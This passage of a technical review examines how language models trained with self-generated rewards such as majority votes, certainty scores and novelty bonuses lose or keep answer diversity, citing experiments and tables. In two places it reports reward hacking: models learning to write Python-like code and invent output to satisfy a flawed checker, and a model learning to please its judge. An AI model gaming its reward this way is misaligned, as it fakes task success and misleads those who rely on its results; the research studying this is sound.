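Random label noise is the simplest case of unrelated errors. Reversing each reward with probability ε multiplies the average reward gap between correct and wrong rollouts by 1 − 2ε, so the expected update is (1 − 2ε)G_label. For any ε below one half, the noise shortens the expected step without changing its direction.

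On Qwen3-4B-Base, the correct-label gradients had a measured coherence of 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was correct and 0.007 where it was wrong. The majority-vote errors had a coherence below 0.0005 in both groups, about the same as for random rewards.

### How closely the updates agree

In their main experiment, Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from majority votes and correct labels on five models before training. They stored a compressed gradient for every rollout, which let them compute the update under any reward from the same text. Because most of a problem's gradient is specific to that problem, even two correct-label updates from different problems are far from parallel. They therefore split the problems into halves and calculated three cosines between updates from different halves: votes with labels (X), labels with labels (Y) and votes with votes (Z). The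 corrected cosine, X/√(YZ), estimates how closely the vote and label updates would align in an unlimited batch.

| Model | Labels with labels | Votes with labels | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
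| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

The estimates can exceed 1, although a true cosine cannot. All five are close to 1, which strongly supports the view for the start of training. Their precision varies, and only the interval for Qwen3-1.7B-Base excludes a true cosine of 0.97, or an angle of 14 degrees.

These comparisons omit problems on which correct labels give no update, though votes can still give one when every rollout is wrong. When all 256 problems in the first Qwen3-4B-Base batch were included, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the vote update went from 14% to 62% longer than the correct-label update, and misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The extra errors may cancel in a large enough batch, but they make up a substantial part of each actual step. They also come from the problems with the rarest correct answers, which matter most for pass@k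 at large k.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

In another test, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct-label rewards. In one version, they chose which rewards to reverse at random. In the other, they reversed the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect rollouts, so the errors pushed the model towards shorter responses on every problem. All figures below are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

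| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Random reversals | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random reversals | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Reversals by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Reversals by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Reversals by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 0.969 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.902 |

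Reversing 20% of the labels at random left the update's direction intact, while reversing the same share according to response length turned it 73 degrees away from the correct direction. Updates from self-certainty and the reward model (a network trained to score responses) also deviated from the correct direction, because both give higher scores to the same kinds of response on every problem. After the researchers adjusted self-certainty for length, the deviation was small for Qwen models, but on the two Llama models the cosine similarity with the correct update was only 0.76 to 0.79.

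The error rate matters unless the errors are unrelated, although Wilson and colleagues conclude that coherence matters and rate does not. When labels were reversed by length, doubling the error rate from 10% to 20% cut the update's cosine with the correct direction from 0.773 to 0.287. Coherence alone doesn't determine the damage. The reward model's errors were more coherent than those from the length rule (0.054 against 0.043 at the 20% rate), but its update stayed within 11 degrees of the correct direction.

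Complete training runs support the distinction between random and patterned errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models for 500 steps on sums of decimal numbers, using a checker that made controlled mistakes. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker accepted every response containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code and invent its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the true value. Accuracy was lower when it accepted them on only one side of the true value than when it accepted them on both sides, even though fewer wrong answers passed in the one-sided case.

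Tolerance of random errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although the theory predicts that the expected update at that rate would point in the same direction as with clean rewards and be 40% as long.

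Errors in majority votes differ from random noise because they are the wrong answers the model gives most often. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested labels of this kind. They took a published dataset of wrong answers generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removed the 16.4% of problems whose supposedly wrong answers were correct or that otherwise failed their checks, and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Final accuracy on MATH-500 was 9% lower than with clean labels and about the same as with a reward that checked only the answer's format. For k above 1, training on the wrong answers lowered pass@k by up to 6.1% relative to the starting model, while training on clean labels raised it.

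This result doesn't refute the theory, because the data contained no correct labels and so no correct signal could remain after the errors cancelled out. Mixtures of correct and wrong labels are more relevant. Accuracy fell by 1.5% with 10% wrong labels, and the drop grew steadily as the share of wrong labels increased. But these labels were fixed and training went through the data three times, so every error recurred. Wilson and colleagues themselves expect errors to accumulate when training returns to the same problems.

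### Votes from an earlier model

Wilson and colleagues tested whether old and new votes of similar accuracy could produce very different updates. They labelled the rollouts of a model at step 20 with the starting model's majority answers. These frozen labels were correct for 33% of problems, and current votes for 35%, but the frozen labels delivered only 63% of the correct-label update, compared with 98% for current votes. Misdirection was 0.29 with frozen labels and 0.24 with current votes. These figures put the update about 25 degrees from the correct direction with frozen labels and 14 degrees with current votes.

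Wilson and colleagues conclude that the labels must come from the current model. But in the earlier experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, long training runs collapsed with the current model's votes and stayed stable with stored ones. Both findings can be right, because current votes give a better direction at any one step but can drift with the model over a long run. Much of the disadvantage of stored votes is also just a smaller gradient, which the optimizer can largely correct for.

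### Effects on pass@64 and majority accuracy

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward, giving both runs the same problems in the same order. At step 10, they tested two runs per reward on the 134 hardest problems of MATH-500, with 64 samples per problem.

| Measure | Majority votes | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one answer | 0.320 | 0.344 |
| Majority accuracy, 64 samples | 0.541 | 0.590 |
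| pass@64 | 0.862 | 0.855 |

The difference in pass@64 is one problem, while the two runs with correct labels differed by three. So there is no sign that votes reduced the range of solvable problems faster than correct labels did, but ten steps may be too few to show such a loss. The table also doesn't show how much either reward had reduced pass@64 since the start of training.

Votes and correct labels differ more clearly in their effect on majority accuracy. At step 20, votes had raised the accuracy of a single answer on all of MATH-500 by 23.7 points, and correct labels had raised it by 26.2. Votes had raised majority accuracy over 64 samples by 2.6 points, and correct labels by 9.9. Votes therefore produced about 90% of the single-answer gain from correct labels, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. Sharpening would produce much the same pattern, because the model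 would give its majority answer more often but rarely change it.

Some majority answers did change on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of these (19.7%) had a correct one by step 20. To estimate how often this happens by chance, Wilson and colleagues split the step-20 samples into two halves. Of the 55 majority answers that were wrong in one half, 4 (7.3%) were correct in the other. Only 3 of the 68 majority answers that were correct at the start became wrong during training. The theorem that treats each problem separately cannot explain the corrected answers, because the model never trained on these problems.

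The numbers are small, however, and comparing 13 of 66 with 4 of 55 directly gives a p-value of about 0.05. Better formatting could also explain some of the repairs, since an answer counts in the vote only if the software can read it. In the correct-label run, the share of training responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps.

### Longer runs and repeated problems

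The training runs lasted 26 steps, with 256 problems per step from a set of 29,000. One pass through that set would take about 113 steps, so the runs could not show what happens when training returns to the same problems.

Over a longer run, errors must also cancel between steps. Wilson and colleagues measured this from step 3 to step 11. The cosine between the errors of two different steps averaged 0.03, compared with 0.40 for correct-label updates and 0.001 for random rewards. The accumulated error grew as T^0.594, where T is the number of steps. Errors of the same size with random signs would have grown as T^0.540, so the actual errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk (p = 0.005). The correct-label signal grew faster, as T^0.762. If these rates persisted, the error would keep shrinking relative to the signal, and collapse would require errors from different steps to point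 in more similar directions later in training.

Some of the measurements remain unexplained. The cosine between the two updates on the same batch was 0.93 at the start, fell to 0.81 at step 10 and reached 0.97 at step 20. Correct-label updates from different problems also agreed unusually poorly at step 10, and a second run showed the same dip. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not remove the gap in majority accuracy at step 10, so noise within single steps is probably not its cause. In the majority-vote run, the average reward exceeded true accuracy by 9 points at first and by 15 points later. That run's entropy rose sharply after step 15, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse why. The model may have become unstable for reasons unrelated to votes, since the share of readable answers in the correct-label run also fell back from 84% to 68% by step 26.

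Errors can become highly coherent in longer runs. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes for up to ten passes through 7,500 MATH problems. Late in training, the model answered 1 to nearly every problem, and rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1. Wilson and colleagues had measured a corrected cosine of 0.998 for the same model before training, so near-perfect agreement at the start does not rule out a later collapse.

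Ye and colleagues also start from the fact that problems share parameters but reach the opposite conclusion. In their simplified model, each answer has a bias term that is the same for every problem. When an answer wins the vote on one problem, the update raises its bias term, which makes the answer slightly more likely on every other problem. The answer then wins more votes, which raises its probability further. Shared parameters can therefore spread a popular wrong answer, though they can also correct a wrong vote.

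Repeated training on a fixed set of problems may also make a model lose correct answers to those problems. Gupta and Joshi cite *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which three models trained on majority votes lost 21.6% of problems and learned only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. Wilson and colleagues counted 13 repairs and 3 losses, but they tested problems outside the training set after a single short run.

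The AIME 2024 result that began this line of research fits the theory less well than it seems to. Zuo and colleagues trained on the same 30 problems for 80 episodes. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal outweighs the problem-specific part only in batches of at least roughly 37 to 66 problems, depending on the model. With 30 problems, errors should cancel only partly within a step and can recur at every pass. Accuracy still tripled, so something besides cancellation, such as better formatting or shorter responses, probably contributed.

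It is hard to tell in advance whether errors will cancel, because measuring their coherence requires the correct answers, which training on votes is meant to do without. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* makes a related point about single problems: if the model prefers a wrong answer, there is generally no way to identify it as wrong without outside information. A labelled sample could supply that information, but the measurement would have to be repeated during training because the errors change with the model.

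## The view that the fault lies in selection without variation

When a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, training can still correct it as long as some rollouts give the right answer, because later updates may make that answer the majority. Zhou and colleagues argue that majority voting fails because it removes those rollouts. They accept voting as a way to select answers, since it keeps training from drifting, but argue that training also needs variation, a steady supply of different solutions to select from. They compare this to biological evolution, where selection works only on a population that varies. They describe diversity collapse as a form of premature convergence, in which the model settles on a few solutions too early. Each round of selection leaves fewer alternatives for the next vote.

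On this view, a wrong vote does little lasting harm if the model still produces correct alternatives afterwards. The remedy is therefore to keep the vote and also reward variety.

### When the majority is wrong

To test the claim, Zhou and colleagues counted how often at least one rollout was right on problems where the majority answer was wrong. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH-500 questions without labels, once with plain majority votes and once with their own method, EVOL-RL. At step 40 the two runs were still similar.

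| | Votes, step 40 | Votes, step 105 | EVOL-RL, step 40 | EVOL-RL, step 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (%) | 75.4 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 78.6 |
| pass@16 (%) | 89.0 | 88.5 | 89.8 | 93.1 |
| Wrong majorities with a correct minority (%) | 45.1 | 38.3 | 45.3 | 55.5 |
| Average response length (tokens) | 524 | 488 | 593 | 1,983 |

Among problems where the majority answer was wrong, the share with a correct minority answer fell from 46.6% to 34.4% over the full 180 steps with voting, and went from 50.1% to 50.9% with EVOL-RL. Both runs started from the same model, so the 3.5-point gap at step 0 roughly indicates the sampling noise, which is much smaller than the fall under voting. Some of that fall could come from rising accuracy, because the problems that still have a wrong majority are the harder ones. But EVOL-RL gained about as much accuracy without a similar fall, which is good evidence that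 voting removes correct alternatives.

There is less evidence that the surviving alternatives win the vote. On AIME 2025, a competition outside the training data, majority accuracy over 16 samples levelled off early when the model was trained on votes alone and kept rising with EVOL-RL. This fits the theory, but the EVOL-RL model had also started writing much longer solutions, and the extra length alone could have improved its majority answers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to correct a persistent wrong majority.

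### How EVOL-RL scores a group of rollouts

EVOL-RL samples as Zuo and colleagues' method does, with 64 solutions for the vote and a random 32 of them for the update. A response without a numerical answer in the required format gets a reward of −1. For the others, the algorithm computes the cosine similarity between the embedding vectors of every pair of solutions. The novelty of rollout i is

u_i = 1 − (α s̄_i + (1 − α) m_i)

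where s̄_i is its average similarity to the other rollouts on the same side of the vote, m_i is its highest similarity to any other rollout, and α is 0.5. The first term penalizes typical solutions and the second penalizes near-copies.

The algorithm then rescales novelty separately within the majority and the minority, so that on each side the least novel rollout has ũ = 0 and the most novel has ũ = 1. The rewards are

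- 0.5 + 0.5ũ for a rollout with the majority answer
- −1 + 0.5ũ for a rollout with any other answer

The two bands, 0.5 to 1 and −1 to −0.5, do not overlap, so a majority rollout always earns more than a minority one.

Suppose three of four rollouts answer 12 and the fourth answers 15. Rollouts 1 and 2 use almost the same algebra, with a similarity of 0.9. Rollout 3 counts cases instead, and its similarity is 0.6 to rollout 1 and 0.7 to rollout 2. Rollout 4 has a similarity of at most 0.5 to any other rollout.

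| Rollout | Answer | s̄ | m | Novelty u | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.175 | 0.57 | +0.40 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.150 | 0.50 | +0.31 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.325 | 1.00 | +0.97 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 15 | – | 0.50 | – | −1.00 | −1.68 | −1.73 |

A plain vote reinforces the three majority solutions equally, whereas EVOL-RL gives the case-counting solution about three times the advantage of rollout 2. This counteracts the feedback loop that favours common solutions. Rollout 4 has no other minority rollout to be compared with, so its rescaled novelty is 0. Even if 15 is correct, rollout 4 receives no more reward than an unreadable response.

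The two methods differ most when all rollouts agree. A plain vote then produces no update. With EVOL-RL, if rollouts 1 to 3 were the whole group, their advantages would be −0.54, −0.86 and +1.40, so training would push the model away from its usual solution even if that solution were correct. Zhou and colleagues rely on this to make a collapsed state unstable. But the rescaling stretches even the smallest difference in novelty across the whole band, so among three solutions that differ only in wording, the most unusually worded one still gets the top reward.

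A minority rollout can also have a positive advantage, which cannot happen under a plain vote. If rewards average out to the middle of each band, this happens only when the winning answer has less than about a sixth of the rollouts.

EVOL-RL also includes an entropy term, with a weight of 0.003, that rewards the model for keeping its next-token probabilities spread out. It also uses asymmetric clipping, as *DAPO* did, which lets a token's probability rise by up to 28%, instead of the usual 20%, before clipping cuts off its gradient. This matters most for novel solutions, whose tokens often start with low probabilities.

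### The theorem and its main limit

Zhou and colleagues prove that rewarding variety can make a model use every correct method. Their simplified objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) + λ Σ_y Σ_y′ π(y) π(y′) d(y, y′)

where r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, d measures how different two solutions are, and λ sets the weight of variety. The second part is the average difference between two independently sampled solutions.

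They assume that the correct solutions fall into at least two methods. Any two solutions that use the same method differ by D_in, and any two that use different methods differ by a larger amount, D_out. They also require λ to be below 1/(2D_max), where D_max is the largest difference between any two solutions. Moving probability from a wrong solution to a correct one then always gains more in correctness than it can lose in variety, so the best model never makes a mistake. The probability it gives to method m is proportional to

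1 / (D_out − D_in + D_in/N_m)

where N_m is the number of solutions that use the method. This is always positive. With D_out = 1 and D_in = 0.2, for example, a method with one solution gets 45% of the probability and a method with ten solutions gets 55%. If λ is zero, the objective is indifferent between these methods.

The main limit of the theorem is that r stands for true correctness, which is not observable in training without labels. If r instead means agreement with a fixed majority answer, the same proof shows that the best model uses every route to that answer and never gives any other. When the majority is wrong, this model therefore never gives the correct answer. The argument about correcting a wrong majority depends on variety in the answers, but the theorem guarantees only variety in the methods used to reach one answer. If correct minority answers survive under EVOL-RL, the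 cause must lie outside the theorem, such as the entropy term or the fact that training stops before it reaches the optimum.

### Results against majority voting and other rewards

For their main result, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority votes | 4.6% | 18.5% |
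| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |

The paper's abstract gives EVOL-RL a pass@1 of 16.4% and a pass@16 of 37.9%. The gap in pass@16 between the two trained models is about seven problems. On the training questions, the vote-trained model scored 16.7% on both pass@1 and pass@16, so it solved five of the 30 problems on every attempt and never solved the rest. He and colleagues' theorem predicts this end state.

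The pattern holds across two model sizes, three training sets and five benchmarks. EVOL-RL had a higher pass@16 than majority voting in all 30 comparisons and beat the starting model in 29, while majority voting lowered pass@16 in 24. In a short, 30-step run of a 35-billion-parameter model, however, majority voting raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 80.8% to 86.2%, and EVOL-RL did only slightly better, at 88.4%.

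Zhou and colleagues also compared EVOL-RL with other self-generated rewards, using the same starting model, questions and number of rollouts. One comparison, on MATH-500, included EMPO, which rewards agreement in meaning, Co-Reward, which rewards agreement between answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it, and ECHO, which combines entropy and confidence. Another used the 7,500 MATH training problems and gave these results, shown as pass@1 / pass@16 in per cent:

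| Training reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| Majority votes | 12.1 / 23.2 | 6.8 / 28.6 |
| Low entropy, per token | 12.5 / 31.3 | 10.5 / 30.8 |
| Low entropy, per sequence | 10.6 / 31.4 | 7.1 / 28.8 |
| Self-consistency | 12.5 / 30.4 | 10.4 / 33.6 |
| EVOL-RL | 20.7 / 47.6 | 17.5 / 39.9 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from both comparisons that a better self-generated reward does not necessarily preserve pass@16, while EVOL-RL improves both accuracy and pass@16. But each competing method kept its own update settings, so EVOL-RL's lead may come partly from its clipping rule and entropy term, which could be added to any of the other rewards.

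### Which component does the work

Zhou and colleagues ran ablations that removed one or two components at a time, and the results justify this concern. All figures are pass@16 percentages for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Components | MATH-500 training, AIME 2024 test | MATH-500 training, AIME 2025 test | AIME 2024 training, AIME 2024 test | AIME 2024 training, AIME 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EVOL-RL | 43.2 | 41.9 | 40.9 | 42.0 |
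| No novelty reward | 27.0 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 37.4 |
| No entropy term | 38.5 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 27.8 |
| No asymmetric clipping | 31.8 | 31.3 | 26.7 | 31.1 |
| Neither entropy term nor asymmetric clipping | 38.8 | 37.4 | 26.9 | 32.2 |
| Majority votes only | 28.0 | 29.9 | 16.7 | 18.5 |

When the model trained on MATH-500, the novelty reward accounted for the entire gain over voting on AIME 2024. When it trained on AIME 2024, the entropy term and asymmetric clipping raised pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 18.5% to 37.4% without the novelty reward, achieving 80% of the full gain. This result is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' statement that such generic measures are "insufficient" to escape the majority's pull, but it fits their broader claim that training needs variation from some source.

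Removing more components did not always do more damage. With MATH-500 training, removing asymmetric clipping alone did more damage than removing both it and the entropy term. With AIME 2024 training, removing the entropy term alone left scores almost the same as the untrained model's on every benchmark, whereas removing both components left clear gains in single-attempt accuracy. The components may interact, or the results may vary from run to run. On a test of 30 problems, a difference of five points is one or two problems.

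A test of the novelty reward's strength more clearly supports keeping selection dominant. Zhou and colleagues varied the width of the two reward bands and averaged pass@16 over four benchmarks. The average rose from 58.0% without novelty to 67.0% at the default width of 0.5, then fell to about 62% at a width of 1 and 52% at a width of 2. At a width of 2, the bands overlap, so a novel minority rollout can receive a higher reward than a typical majority one. Pass@1 on MATH-500 was only 36.4% at that width, compared with 67.4% for the starting model.

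The three components also helped when the reward came from correct labels, raising pass@16 by 7% to 12% on the two AIME sets. A lack of variation is therefore a problem even when the reward does not come from votes.

An outside test of EVOL-RL produced much worse results. Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for their own method in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*. Averaged over nine benchmarks, its pass@1 was 0.7 to 1.4 points below plain voting's for each of four models. After the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained on MATH-500 with EVOL-RL, its pass@1 and pass@32 on held-out problems from that set were both 4%. Its pass@32 had been 45% before training, and was 31% after training with plain voting. When they trained on three subjects in sequence, EVOL-RL's answers became concentrated, its responses shortened and its pass@32 fell, which they interpret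 as collapse.

Their settings were quite different from the original. The learning rate was 20 times as high, each group had 16 rollouts, and the clipping parameter was the usual 0.2. They also mention only the novelty reward when describing EVOL-RL. If they left out the other two components, the result does not contradict Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but it suggests that a novelty reward alone does not reliably prevent collapse.

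### Sixteen attempts and larger numbers

Training can raise a model's pass@16 while reducing the number of problems it is likely to solve in hundreds of attempts. This would happen, for example, if training raised the success rate on one problem from 5% to 20% and lowered it on another from 0.5% to zero.

| | pass@16 before | pass@16 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
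| First problem | 0.56 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second problem | 0.08 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.32** | **0.49** | **0.86** | **0.50** |

Pass@16 rises by half while pass@256 falls by more than a third. In Yue and colleagues' experiments with correct labels, the starting models overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so a test that stops at 16 can miss this reversal entirely. Zhou and colleagues have shown that EVOL-RL avoids the early loss caused by voting, but it is still unknown whether it also preserves rare solutions.

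### Different methods or different wording

The novelty reward is meant to preserve different ways of reasoning, but it measures the distance between embeddings. To check whether this distance reflects differences in reasoning, Zhou and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to classify whether pairs of solutions took the same approach. Its classifications matched the embedding similarity for 83.9% of the pairs. The pairs came only from the most similar and least similar thirds, which makes agreement easier to reach, and the model still classified 23% of the high-similarity pairs as using different approaches. In contrast, the reward has to rank solutions that share an answer and may be much closer together.

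They also had DeepSeek-V3.2 reword 300 solutions without changing the reasoning. The average similarity between a solution and its reworded version was 0.834, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem. They conclude that rewording moves a solution "only marginally". But identical texts have a similarity of 1, so rewording lowered similarity about half as much as switching to a different solution did. A model could therefore gain a good deal of novelty by changing its phrasing.

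Human judgments support the same conclusion. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 17 annotators whether pairs of correct solutions to MATH problems used the same approach. They found that light rewording, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, could push two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches. Of the three pairwise measures they tested, embedding distance was the worst at distinguishing the two kinds of pair, behind even simple overlap in two-word sequences.

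Lee and colleagues also tested training that rewards embedding diversity, although with correct labels and not with EVOL-RL. They used a language model to count the distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| With a reward for embedding diversity | 1.85 | 1.51 |

The diversity reward barely helped the smaller model and made the loss worse in the larger one. Rewarding the number of approaches directly also failed. When a language model judged the approaches during training, a second judge found fewer approaches than it found after ordinary GRPO, because the trained model had learned to score well with the first judge.

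These results may not carry over fully to EVOL-RL, which produces much longer solutions. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the judge agreed with the embeddings on 75% of pairs when responses were under 3,000 tokens and on 92% when they were over 6,000. Zhou and colleagues also compared correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems directly and found that the share of pairs with different approaches rose from 11.1% before training to 22.2% after EVOL-RL. The comparison used only 25 pairs before training and 51 after, so the difference could easily be chance. It also included no vote-trained model.

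The improvement in pass@16 does not depend on the answer to this question, because pass@k counts only final answers. But the explanation that EVOL-RL works by preserving different methods remains poorly supported.

### Faults in the vote itself

Mehrish (2026) questions whether voting is a sound way to select and, in *CoRE*, changes the selection rule instead of adding novelty. The method links rollouts by their answers, the similarity of their reasoning and the model's confidence, then selects the most cohesive set, which can be a correct minority. Similar reasoning therefore counts in a rollout's favour, whereas EVOL-RL penalises it. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for voting. Its advantage over voting reached 7.5 points where the vote was contestable.

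Voting is clearly the wrong rule when a problem has several right answers. A vote treats a rare answer as probably wrong, but preserving diversity requires rewarding it, which *MS-TTRL* describes as a "frequency conflict". EVOL-RL has the same conflict because it places every valid answer except the most common one in the negative band.

The paper's experiments include three kinds of puzzle whose valid answers a program can list: causal graphs that explain a set of observations, block structures that match a view from above, and logical expressions that fit given inputs and outputs. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, as solution coverage in per cent:

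| Training | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 36.9 | 9.1 | 26.0 |
| Votes plus a reward for varied reasoning | 36.9 | 9.5 | 26.8 |
| MS-TTRL | 61.7 | 57.1 | 48.0 |
| Correct labels, with extra reward for rare answers | 65.2 | 54.5 | 46.5 |

On the block structures, the vote-trained model was right 99.9% of the time but in effect always gave the same answer. Rewarding varied reasoning hardly changed this, because different chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer. Accepting more than one answer per vote did not help either. When the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was trained with the two most common answers both counted as correct, its accuracy on the causal graphs fell from 99.97% to 19%, because the second most common answer was often wrong.

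MS-TTRL replaces the vote with self-verification. The model checks each distinct answer eight times against the conditions of the problem. Answers that pass at least seven checks count as correct, and those that pass four or fewer count as wrong and earn nothing. An answer in between earns its pass rate as a provisional reward, and the model checks it again when the problem returns. For an accepted answer that appears n times among G rollouts, the reward is

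0.9 + 0.1 · G/n

With eight rollouts, an answer that appears once earns 1.7 and one that appears seven times earns 1.01. Without the rarity bonus, Qwen3-1.7B's coverage on the block structures dropped from 28.4% to 10.4%. When the bonus also went to uncertain answers, accuracy on the causal graphs dropped from 93.8% to 59.6%, because training amplified rare mistakes.

These results support the call for variation, but they also show that variation needs a selection rule that does not depend on how common an answer is. The puzzles suit self-verification because their rules make answers fairly easy to check. On MACE-Math, where the task is to find numbers with a given property, MS-TTRL covered 44.3% of the valid answers, compared with 34.4% for voting and 68.2% for training with correct labels. The untrained model still covered more than MS-TTRL.

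## Whether self-generated rewards narrow a model faster than correct labels

Training with correct labels also narrows a model, so a fair test of self-generated rewards needs two training runs that differ only in the reward, with the same starting model, problems, number of steps and sampling settings.

Comparing the models after the same number of steps can still be misleading, because certainty rewards produce updates from far more groups of rollouts than correct labels do. The same number of steps can therefore change one model much more than the other, and a reward that hardly changes a model will also preserve its variety. A second comparison at equal pass@1 is needed to show how much variety each model lost in reaching the same accuracy.

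The comparison should also measure diversity by something other than entropy. Certainty rewards directly reward low entropy, so a fall in entropy partly just confirms that training worked. Pass@k, or a count of distinct final answers like the one Ye and colleagues used, avoids this problem. Each available comparison meets only some of these conditions.

### Certainty rewards on programming problems

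Jin and colleagues came closest to a fair test of certainty rewards. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 competition programming problems. One run rewarded programs that passed a set of tests. Four others each used a different certainty reward: self-certainty, token entropy, the trajectory reward, or probability disparity, which is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. All runs used 16 rollouts per problem and no drift penalty. Each batch had 64 problems, so 100 steps covered slightly less than one pass through the data.

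| Measure | Early in training | Test-based reward, step 100 | Certainty rewards, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Response length (tokens) | about 7,300 | about 5,300 | 731–1,049 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 11.4 | 4.2–5.3 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017–0.030 |

Trajectory entropy is the average negative log-probability per token. The certainty-trained models also wrote much shorter responses, so the difference over a whole solution is even larger. Entropy times length is about 4,900 nats for the test-based reward and at most about 220 nats for the certainty rewards.

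The pass@k results on programming problems are much less dramatic. On LiveCodeBench, at step 80 and with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the test-trained model had a pass@1 of 17.9% and a pass@8 of 30.8%. The two best certainty-trained models had pass@1 scores of 14.7% and 14.0%, and pass@8 scores of 26.9% and 26.5%. They were less accurate, but seven extra attempts raised their scores by 12.2 and 12.5 points, almost as much as the 12.9 points gained by the test-trained model.

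A clearer loss appeared on AIME 2024, where pass@32 under probability disparity fell from 76.7% to 60.0% (from 23 of the 30 problems to 18) between steps 80 and 105. Jin and colleagues contrast this with the test-trained model's majority accuracy, which rose from 76.7% to 80.0%. Majority accuracy and pass@32 are different measures, but a majority answer can be correct only if at least one sample is, so the test-trained model's pass@32 must have been at least 80.0%. The result covers only one of the four rewards and a small set of problems.

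Results were much better early in training. The model trained with the token-entropy reward scored 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30, above the 15.4% that the model trained with the test-based reward scored at step 100, but its accuracy then declined. In a separate experiment, a model trained with the trajectory reward directly on 279 LiveCodeBench problems reached a pass@32 of about 80% on AIME 2024 at step 50, and its responses shortened sharply only around step 70.

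The models failed differently with longer training. By steps 150 to 170, every certainty reward except self-certainty had lengthened responses to around 8,000 tokens, close to the limit, and reduced entropy to near zero. Accuracy under these rewards was still between 13.3% and 13.9%. Under self-certainty, responses stayed short and accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200.

Jin and colleagues also trained certainty-trained models for another 40 steps with the test-based reward, to see whether correct feedback could undo the damage. They conclude that it could not repair models taken from late in certainty training, but their results are mixed. The self-certainty model reached only 12.0% accuracy when this extra training started from step 105, compared with 15.1% from step 50. The token-entropy model recovered almost completely, reaching 14.8% from the later checkpoint and 15.1% from the earlier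 one.

A larger model, Qwen3-4B, narrowed without losing accuracy. It reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench with the self-certainty reward, compared with 34.6% with the test-based reward. In all three models that Jin and colleagues tested, entropy fell towards zero under certainty rewards but stayed above 0.8 under the test-based reward.

### Wrong majorities and sampling noise

A majority vote can be wrong for two reasons, and only one of them steadily narrows the model onto a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates them for a problem with two possible answers. Let ρ be the chance that a rollout is correct. Let B be 1 if the wrong answer is the more probable one and 0 otherwise, and let V be the chance that a vote among m rollouts picks the less probable answer. Then

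P(vote is wrong) = B + (1 − 2B)V, with V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

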